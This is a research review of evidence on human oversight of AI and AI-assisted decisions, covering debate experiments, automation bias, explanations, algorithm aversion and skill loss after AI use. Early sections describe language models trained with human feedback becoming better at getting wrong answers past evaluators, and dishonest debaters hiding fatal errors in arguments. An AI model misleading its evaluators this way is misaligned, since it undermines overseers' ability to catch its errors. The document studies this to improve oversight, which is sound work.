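In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that people judging debates between AIs were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without any help from the story. That 28-point gain shows that debate can pass on information, but so could a summary or a single honest adviser. Comparing debate with consultancy better tests whether the argument between two sides helps.

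Hiding a story from the judge ensures that the judge lacks the relevant facts, while researchers still have a reliable answer key. But judges can understand those facts as soon as they see them, so one well-chosen quotation may settle the question. By contrast, someone who can't follow a proof may still be unable to judge it after seeing the crucial line. These experiments therefore test oversight of an AI that has more information than the reviewer, and are weaker evidence about oversight of an AI that has greater ability.

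*Debate update* describes an earlier test with human debaters and judges that found a problem such stories may not reveal. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. A judge may know that a long technical argument must be wrong somewhere and still be unable to find the mistake.

A project at New York University tried to create a gap in ability by asking people who couldn't program to judge what a piece of code would output, which researchers could check by running it. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team abandoned the design after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers. An experiment using a model with this weakness will make oversight look easier than it is.

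Training a model on human feedback can make its wrong answers more convincing, even if nobody intends it to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues compared models before and after such training. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about stories or solutions to programming problems, and the researchers could check both independently. The training did not make the models more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

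The untrained model is the right control for the claim that training made errors harder to catch. Training may also have made correct answers more convincing, so evaluators may have accepted more answers overall, correct or not. The time limit matters too, because evaluators who could read the whole story or test the program thoroughly might have caught many of these errors.

### When the judge is another model

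Model judges are much cheaper than human ones. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from language models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (p = 0.07). The models had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training, so debate gave them less new information than it gave people.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate outperformed consultancy only when the judge model was above a certain level of ability. That threshold can't be applied directly to people, because they differ from models in more ways than their scores.

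Giving a model a human-like persona doesn't solve this problem. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, models with personas were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. These models may be useful judges, but their higher accuracy isn't evidence that they respond to arguments as people do. Before using models to predict how well human reviewers will perform, researchers should check that both make the same mistakes on the same claims.

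## Which findings on AI-assisted decisions hold up

A finding about AI-assisted decisions deserves confidence if several independent teams have obtained it in studies with enough participants and enough cases where the AI was wrong. The studies also need to include the comparison group that the claim requires and report results separately for right and wrong advice. At least some of them should test people on work they know. Hardly any single study meets all these criteria, but a finding can still be solid if the studies behind it have different weaknesses.

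### People with AI often do worse than the AI alone

On average, people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This finding holds up well for tasks where the AI recommends a complete answer and a person has the final say.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only studies that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and that gave enough detail to calculate an effect size. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) analyses 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The table gives the pooled results in Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples.

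| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Experiments behind the second comparison | 106 | 54 |

The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is often high partly by luck. If 50 people work alone and are exactly as good as the AI, luck raises the baseline by about 0.06 standard deviations. The bias is smaller when one partner is clearly better, so it can explain only a small part of either deficit.

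Publication bias is unlikely to explain this result, since journals would presumably prefer studies in which people and AI achieve more together. In the 2024 analysis, small studies did not report systematically different results for the second comparison, and the estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single paper was left out. In both analyses, however, small studies reported larger benefits over people working alone, so those benefits are probably somewhat exaggerated.

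The 2026 result is less secure than the number of papers suggests. Only 54 of its 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and excluding eight outliers shrinks the deficit to −0.20. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI's decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions. Still, the result is useful evidence about newer systems. Recchia and colleagues note that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the deficit was disappearing.

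The experiments behind these averages had very different results. Chance differences between participants account for only about 2% of the variation in the 2024 results. Performance depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

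One of the included studies shows both patterns, using the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, a gain of 14 of the 18 points they could have gained by copying it. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible but untested.

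The 2024 analysis also found losses when people chose between set options (g = −0.27) and a possible gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The difference is statistically significant, but the gain is not, because it is based on only 34 effect sizes. In the 2026 data, the AI alone did much better than people on decisions and about as well as them on creative tasks. The type of task may therefore matter partly because it determines whether the person or the AI performs better.

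Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 conclusion is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study lasted one session, with 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included any feedback. Results were better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), but the interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.69, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback. The criticism is a good reason to test feedback directly, but it doesn't change the finding for people who never learn whether they were right, as often happens at work.

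Doctors can show the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. But a written case already contains the information a doctor would have to gather from a patient, so this result doesn't show that the model could replace a consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

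As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, so people who can overrule it will probably lower its accuracy more often. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, and few of these experiments weighted errors by severity. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the finding is also weak evidence about arrangements in which people and AI do separate parts of a job. The few experiments that tested such arrangements had better results in both analyses.

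### People follow wrong advice they would have avoided alone

Wrong advice from AI misleads people, including experts. This effect is well established, but its size varies so much that no single rate of over-reliance applies across jobs or systems.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies, 11 of them in healthcare, with 19,774 participants in total. Most of the studies report that people followed wrong recommendations, so the result isn't limited to one laboratory or profession. However, the review doesn't pool the results, and its search terms included "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which favours studies designed to look for the problem. The most common measure was agreement with wrong recommendations. Without a comparison with unaided decisions, that measure includes mistakes people would have made anyway.

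*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides that comparison. In the last of its three preregistered experiments, 243 people recruited online looked at pictures of imaginary tissue samples and judged whether dark or light cells were more common, which determined the diagnosis. Some worked alone, and others saw a simulated AI's recommendations, with or without a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, and all 10 had 60% dark cells.

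| Group | Errors where the AI was wrong (60% dark cells) | Errors on equally close samples where the AI was right (40% dark cells) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 13% |
| AI with a warning | 32% | 5% |
| AI without a warning | 35% | 3% |

The AI therefore led people to answer incorrectly on about 30% of the samples it got wrong. People could see the samples while they read the advice, and nearly everyone who worked alone classified them correctly, so difficulty can't explain the result. The AI also prevented some errors on the other close samples. Over all 60 samples, people made mistakes about 3% of the time without the AI and just over 6% with it. The error rate rose because the task was so easy that the AI could rarely help.

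Evidence about experts comes mainly from medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The British mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues also suggests that wrong advice reduces accuracy, although its readers always worked without the AI first. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Bond and colleagues in which 30 doctors read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Incorrect computer diagnoses were associated with a fall in accuracy from 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology and from 86% to 27% among the others.

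The problem also occurs with language models and trained users. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group scored 14 points lower after statistical adjustment, with an interval from 8 to 20 points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

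But that trial had no group without AI, so some of the 28-point difference may have come from the second group missing out on help rather than from harm caused by the errors.

Studies of errors that occur naturally in ordinary care are valuable even without a control group. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong interpretation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

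Experts usually follow wrong advice less often than novices do, but they still follow some of it. Romeo and Conti cite a study of 210 nurses and physicians in which those with better diagnostic skills or training in wound care agreed less often with wrong advice about wounds. Experts may also benefit less from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists.

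In public administration, the evidence is less consistent. Romeo and Conti report that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found "selective adherence" instead of automation bias in decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched their stereotypes. Among teachers with similarly low scores, they were more likely to end the contracts of those with Moroccan-sounding names than those of Dutch teachers. Two other studies in the review found that people mainly followed advice that confirmed what they already thought.

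These results contradict the idea that people defer to whatever a machine recommends, but not the narrower finding about wrong advice. An official who follows only the recommendations that fit a prejudice will reject some of the AI's errors and accept others. The accepted errors will mostly affect the same group of people, which an average rate of over-reliance would not show.

Warnings seem to help a little. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, a general warning reduced errors on the samples the AI got wrong from about 30% to 17%. In their third, the same warning reduced them only from 35% to 32%, which could easily be chance. Combining the two experiments gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 1 to 16. The warned groups did about as well as the others when the AI was right, but the samples were easy to check, so a warning could do more harm in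 a harder task. Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer and got a similarly uncertain result.

Vicente and Matute also recommend emphasising an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. In their first experiment, students who had read that 20% of recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the relevant samples, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant, and only in the second half of the work with AI. In that half, the comparison between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" gave a p-value of 0.997, so the experiment provides almost no evidence that the wording matters.

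### Explanations do not dependably help people catch errors

Some explanations of an AI's advice improve people's decisions, but adding one to a system doesn't guarantee that people will tell right advice from wrong. Many researchers had expected people to notice an AI's mistakes if they could see its reasons.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, published by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, reports the law-test experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Earlier experiments had found that explanations helped, but their AI was better than the people using it, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues used an AI more evenly matched with the people. Its explanations made people more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong, and did not raise their scores.

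A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. Haag's 2025 meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, found that people did better with AI that gave explanations than without AI, but that the explanations weren't the main reason. Its results also varied with the studies' risk of bias. Haag (2026) extended the comparison with unaided decisions to 4,589 participants, but that comparison alone can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice.

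The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is more favourable to explanations. It found that generative AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it explained its output (p = 0.002). But the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have used better AI or easier tasks. They describe such differences as a source of hypotheses, which is a fair description of this one. The result also concerns total performance, which can improve even if people accept more errors.

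Individual experiments that report results separately for right and wrong advice are more informative. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers whether they were correct or incorrect. Romeo and Conti describe a similar pattern in a study of radiologists. Heatmaps marking suspicious areas on mammograms improved accuracy only when the AI was right and tended to cause over-diagnosis when it was wrong, but the overall differences between the groups were not significant.

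A recent experiment in radiology seems to be an important exception. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a description and a scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| GPT-4's output | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
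|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning and a diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points (p = 0.04). But GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, which could account for up to 5 of those points. When Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so the explanation may have contributed to the advantage.

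Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. But the last column of the table gives little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Those percentages are based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format. The list of five diagnoses looks worse, perhaps because five sets of reasons made the first choice seem well considered.

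Examples of similar past cases may be another exception. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which examples were the only type of explanation that improved overall performance, for both tabular data and text. But an experiment described earlier found that people who see examples can become better at accepting right advice and worse at rejecting wrong advice.

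Feedback might make explanations more useful, because people could learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany errors. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, human-AI teams did worse than the better partner alone in experiments with explanations but no feedback (g = −0.31). Experiments with both showed a possible gain (g = 0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48), but they contributed only 24 effect sizes, so the idea is promising enough to test but not yet a result to rely on.

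There is stronger evidence for making people think before they see the AI's advice than for explaining the advice to them. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that tested measures such as asking participants for their own answer first or making them wait for the AI's. Participants relied less on wrong recommendations with these measures than with simple explanations, but they liked the more demanding versions less.

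Much of this research predates current language models, and the explanations it tested typically highlighted words or listed the features behind a prediction. A current model can cite a document, show a calculation or write a test for its own code, which may let a person check an answer without knowing how to produce it. It can also write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The older experiments can't show which effect will be larger. To find out, studies of new kinds of explanation need to include enough wrong answers with convincing explanations.

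### People are neither generally averse to algorithms nor generally fond of them

The results of *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) and *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) are compatible because the experiments tested different questions, although the two papers seem to disagree about whether people want advice from machines. Neither title holds up as a general description of people.

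| | Algorithm aversion (2015) | Algorithm appreciation (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| What participants knew | Some had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes | They saw advice with a label, but no record of its mistakes |
| Comparison | The algorithm's forecasts or a person's | The same advice, labelled as coming from an algorithm or from people |
| Measure | Which forecasts they chose to base their pay on | How far they moved their own estimate towards the advice |
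| Main result | People chose the algorithm less often after seeing it err, even when it had outperformed the person | People gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's |

The same person could both appreciate and neglect an algorithm. Suppose someone gives an algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.4 and another person's estimate a weight of 0.3, but would be most accurate by giving the algorithm a weight of 0.8. They appreciate the algorithm because they give it more weight than human advice, but they also neglect it because they give it less weight than would be most accurate. Many of the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment neglected the AI in this sense, since they overrode a nearly perfect AI on 15% of applications.

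Other researchers have found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make errors. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol (2017) in which people relied less on an algorithm's advice after it erred. It also describes a 2020 review by Burton and colleagues that attributes aversion to algorithms to false expectations, a lack of control and several other causes. Someone who expects a machine to be perfect learns more from its first mistake than someone who expects it to be right 80% of the time.

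But people don't always stop relying on an AI after seeing it make errors. In the last experiment by Vicente and Matute, more than 80% of the people with AI said they had noticed mistakes in its recommendations. They estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, yet they still made errors on about a third of the samples it got wrong. This may be partly because the AI made no mistakes in the first ten samples. Romeo and Conti cite a study in which people relied on a system more if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

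Experiments that change only the label have mixed results too. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality but relied on it anyway, so a questionnaire alone would have shown an aversion that was absent from their decisions. In a financial trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), participants relied more on advice labelled as AI, even when it contradicted other information they had.

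Resistance to algorithms also depends on the task and the person's expertise. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists emotional or subjective tasks and high-risk decisions among the situations where people resist algorithms. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that aversion is often stronger among experts. This may be prejudice, or it may be sensible, because experts have less to gain from advice and are better able to question it. To tell which, researchers have to compare how much experts relied on the advice with how much reliance would have produced the best decisions.

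The narrower results are therefore more useful than either title. People often use an algorithm less after watching it fail, and they sometimes give more weight to a numerical estimate if they think a machine produced it. Both original papers date from before chatbots, when an algorithm's advice was usually a number from a statistical model. Many participants have now spent years using AI that writes fluently and makes mistakes they have seen for themselves, so the label "AI" probably creates different expectations than "algorithm" did in 2015. Those expectations will keep changing, so the average reaction to the label is one of the least durable things a study can measure.

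## Which findings on skill and effort after AI use hold up

People who do badly without AI after using it may only have been disrupted by losing it. Or they may have learned less than they would have without AI, lost a skill they once had, or become worse at thinking in general. Headlines often merge these four claims, but each needs separate evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What else could explain a low score |
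|---|---|---|
| People do worse when AI is suddenly removed | Random assignment, a test soon afterwards, and a control group that loses an equally useful aid | They learned less while they had the AI |
| People learn less while using AI | Material new to everyone, and an unaided test days or weeks later | The interruption, if the test comes straight after the AI disappears |
| People lose skills they had | Unaided scores before and after months of use, and similar people without AI over the same months | Harder cases, the season or less attention |
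| People's thinking declines in general | Tests of reasoning unrelated to the AI tasks, before and after long use, with random assignment | People who think less carefully use AI more |

Researchers who test people only at the end of a study can't tell whether the AI group learned less than the control group or lost skill it already had. Suppose the AI group scores 60% on an unaided test and the control group scores 70%. If both groups would have scored 50% beforehand, the AI group learned half as much as the control group but lost nothing. If both would have scored 70%, the AI group lost ten points.

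### People do worse after losing an AI that gave them answers

This finding holds up for tests taken soon afterwards on material practised with the AI. The best evidence is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms. Some students practised with GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, some with GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer, and a control group practised without AI. All then took a test without AI. The results below are from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

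| Tool | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No different |

The 17% is a relative figure. If the control group had scored 50% on the test, the GPT Base group would have scored about 41.5%, a gap of 8.5 percentage points.

The shock of losing a tool is unlikely to explain the result, because the GPT Tutor group lost an aid that had helped them even more during practice, yet did as well as the control group. The GPT Base group probably did worse because the chatbot had done the work they were supposed to do themselves during practice. In the larger fractions experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues, people who lost an answer-giving chatbot also did slightly worse, but that experiment had no second chatbot to help explain why.

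Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints, but it also had the teachers' solutions and so made fewer mistakes. Testing a chatbot that gave complete and correct answers would show how much of the gap in test scores was due to the hints. Bastani and colleagues tested students soon after practice, so their results also don't show whether the gap would have lasted until the end of the year.

The later title, which includes the words "Without Guardrails", is better than the preprint's broader title, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The students' own judgments would have been unreliable evidence, since those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

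### People learn less when AI does the work they need to practise

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote two features using Trio, a Python library they didn't know. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that could write all of the code, and everyone took a quiz immediately afterwards. The engineers had no existing skill with Trio, so they couldn't have lost any. Suddenly losing the assistant is also a less likely explanation for the quiz results than for those of the Turkish trial, because the assistant had helped with a different kind of task.

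The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67% (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, calls this "17% lower". The gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group had about a quarter fewer correct answers. The description of the summary's chart gives about 65% for the group without AI, which would make the gap 15 points.

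With 26 people per group, the confidence interval for the effect size (d) runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. An estimate had to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the true effect is probably smaller than the one reported. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The engineers without AI ran into more errors, including errors involving the Trio concepts on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing those errors taught them how to debug, and the gap in quiz scores was indeed largest on the debugging questions. A good test of this explanation would be to give people an assistant that points out the same errors but leaves them to make the fixes.

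Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users by how they worked. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or debug their code and averaged below 40%. Another twelve asked for explanations or only asked conceptual questions, and averaged 65% or more, about the same as the people without AI. These twelve may already have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The smallest category had only two people, so the categories are too weak a basis for a company's training rules. But the pattern fits the Turkish result, where the researchers assigned the chatbots to students.

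*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 programming students who used AI with 26 who didn't. Right after the session, 48% of the AI users and 85% of the others could accurately recall a line of their code. At a later test, 41% of the AI users and 4% of the others could recall nothing. But the students without AI had spent 24 minutes on the work, compared with 16 for the AI users, and recall is a poor test of understanding, as it was for the essays.

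Other randomised trials have found that AI improves learning. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an exam that paid them for doing well. Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. Students who could use the tutor from the start also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read alone first. If the three groups were equal in size, the standard error of this second difference would be about 0.13 before statistical adjustment, so the finding needs replication. Still, it is evidence against a rule that students should always work alone before they consult an AI.

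AI can also help students without giving them answers. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes a system that chose problems of the right difficulty for each student. Students who used it scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam taken without AI.

The claim that AI reduces learning is therefore too broad. People who hand over to AI the part of a task they are trying to learn seem to learn less of it, at least in the short run, while people who use AI for explanations or suitable exercises may learn as much as before or more. How long either effect lasts is much less certain. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use, but that doesn't show whether students remember the material months later. *Making AI Tutoring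 Productive* used a better design for that question, randomising more than 6,000 middle-school students and testing them a week later on both practised and unpractised material.

This conclusion could change soon. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford SCALE, 2026) counted 52 causal studies of generative AI in education in November, up from 20 in March.

### A trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors

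*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest university trial so far, in which 2,379 students at the University of Maryland took courses with or without a study assistant based on GPT-4o. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the classes with the assistant. Participation in the online learning system was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

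However, the researchers randomised instructors rather than students. Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 15 of the 30 instructors added the assistant to their classes and the other 15 didn't. Suppose the standard deviation of instructors' average grades is 0.4 times that of individual students' grades. Two random groups of 15 instructors would then typically differ by about 0.15 student standard deviations even if nobody had an assistant. On that assumption, the 2,379 students provide about as much information as 176 independent ones, and larger classes would barely help. Liu, Sweet and colleagues reduced the problem by randomising within blocks of identical or similar courses, but the same-course comparison rests on even fewer instructors.

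Instructors usually also decide the grades. A strict grader lowers the average grade without teaching any less, and an instructor who sets few online quizzes will record little online participation. Chance differences between the instructors who got the assistant and those who didn't could therefore affect both main outcomes.

Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, with a p-value below 0.10 but evidently not below the usual 0.05. The October abstract reported only the same-course figure of 0.37. A later version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports both, and its title more accurately describes the treatment as access.

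Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access to the assistant ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, and uptake was similar in the same-course sections, an average drop of 0.37 standard deviations means that users' grades fell by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), enough to move an average student into the bottom 1%.

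Bartanen concludes that one could reasonably dismiss the findings on these grounds. That is right for the claim that using the assistant made students learn less, but the trial could still have detected an effect that doesn't depend on students using it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues say readers must take the wider AI environment into account. For example, students may have treated the assistant as permission to use other chatbots. Instructors may also have changed how they taught. Surveying both groups about their use of other chatbots would help test the first explanation. The same instructors' grades from earlier terms, and a common exam marked by people who didn't know which group a student was in, would show whether students had learned less at all.

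The trial is also weak evidence about tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and Bartanen notes that only two instructors were using the mode that guides students towards an answer at the end of the term. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

The number of participants also needs explaining. EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, a conference listing for the project, mentions over 40 instructors and 3,000 students. These figures may include people who signed up but never started. But if ten or more instructors left after learning which group they were in, the comparison may no longer be fair.

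Comparing users with non-users wouldn't solve the problem of low uptake, because students choose whether to use the tool. Jing Liu's other October study, which Barshay also describes, followed 6,000 Arizona middle-school students whose teachers could assign practice with an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but they may just have been keener on mathematics.

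The most secure finding from the Maryland trial is that students mostly ignored the assistant. Low uptake isn't unusual. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials with younger children in which nearly half of the control students never opened an AI literacy tutor, even though they had session time set aside for it. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is holding off on a wider release. That is sensible because the trial provides no evidence of a benefit, but the trial doesn't show that AI tutoring lowers grades either.

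### Lasting loss of skill is unproven

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. They counted only procedures done without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%).

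The interval for this six-point fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points, is almost exactly what you get if you treat all 1,443 procedures as independent. If some doctors changed much more than others, the true uncertainty is larger. Because every centre introduced the AI, the fall could reflect the season, a change in patients or an existing trend. There was still a decline after adjusting for other factors, but only factors the centres had recorded could be included.

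In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the doctors used a similar system. They measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means doctors became less likely to find something.

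| | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection later | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors, still using AI on other patients | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors, after AI was removed | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors, after AI was removed | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Norwegian result does not clearly contradict the Polish one, because the two odds ratios for experienced doctors are only about 1.8 standard errors apart. The Norwegian interval includes both a small improvement and a fall from 28% to 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish fall.

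Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be true if the decline is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on. A doctor used to the AI's prompts may search less carefully on days without it, and recover after a few weeks. This lapse of attention would be dangerous for patients examined on those days, but the doctor would not have lost the skill.

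Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill in the Norwegian study, because all the doctors went through the three phases in the same order, and the less experienced group's last phase came on average 17 months after its first. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection after AI arrived, has the same problem with learning because it ran for three years.

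Researchers could separate the effect of AI from these trends by including a group of doctors who work without AI throughout the study. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 813 independent procedures before and the same number after. Comparing that fall with the change in a second group takes twice as many procedures per group in each period, or about 6,500 in total. Hospitals could collect the data during a staggered rollout, then keep measuring for a year after some doctors stop using the AI. To distinguish skill from attention, researchers could also show the doctors recorded procedures containing known polyps and tell them that no AI will help.

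Doctors may detect less in procedures they do without AI during periods when they use it for other procedures. Nobody has shown that they lose the ability permanently, and the longest of these studies covers only a few years.

### There is no good evidence that AI weakens thinking in general

Neither the trials above nor the brain-activity study by Kosmyna and colleagues tested whether people became worse at thinking about things unrelated to the task.

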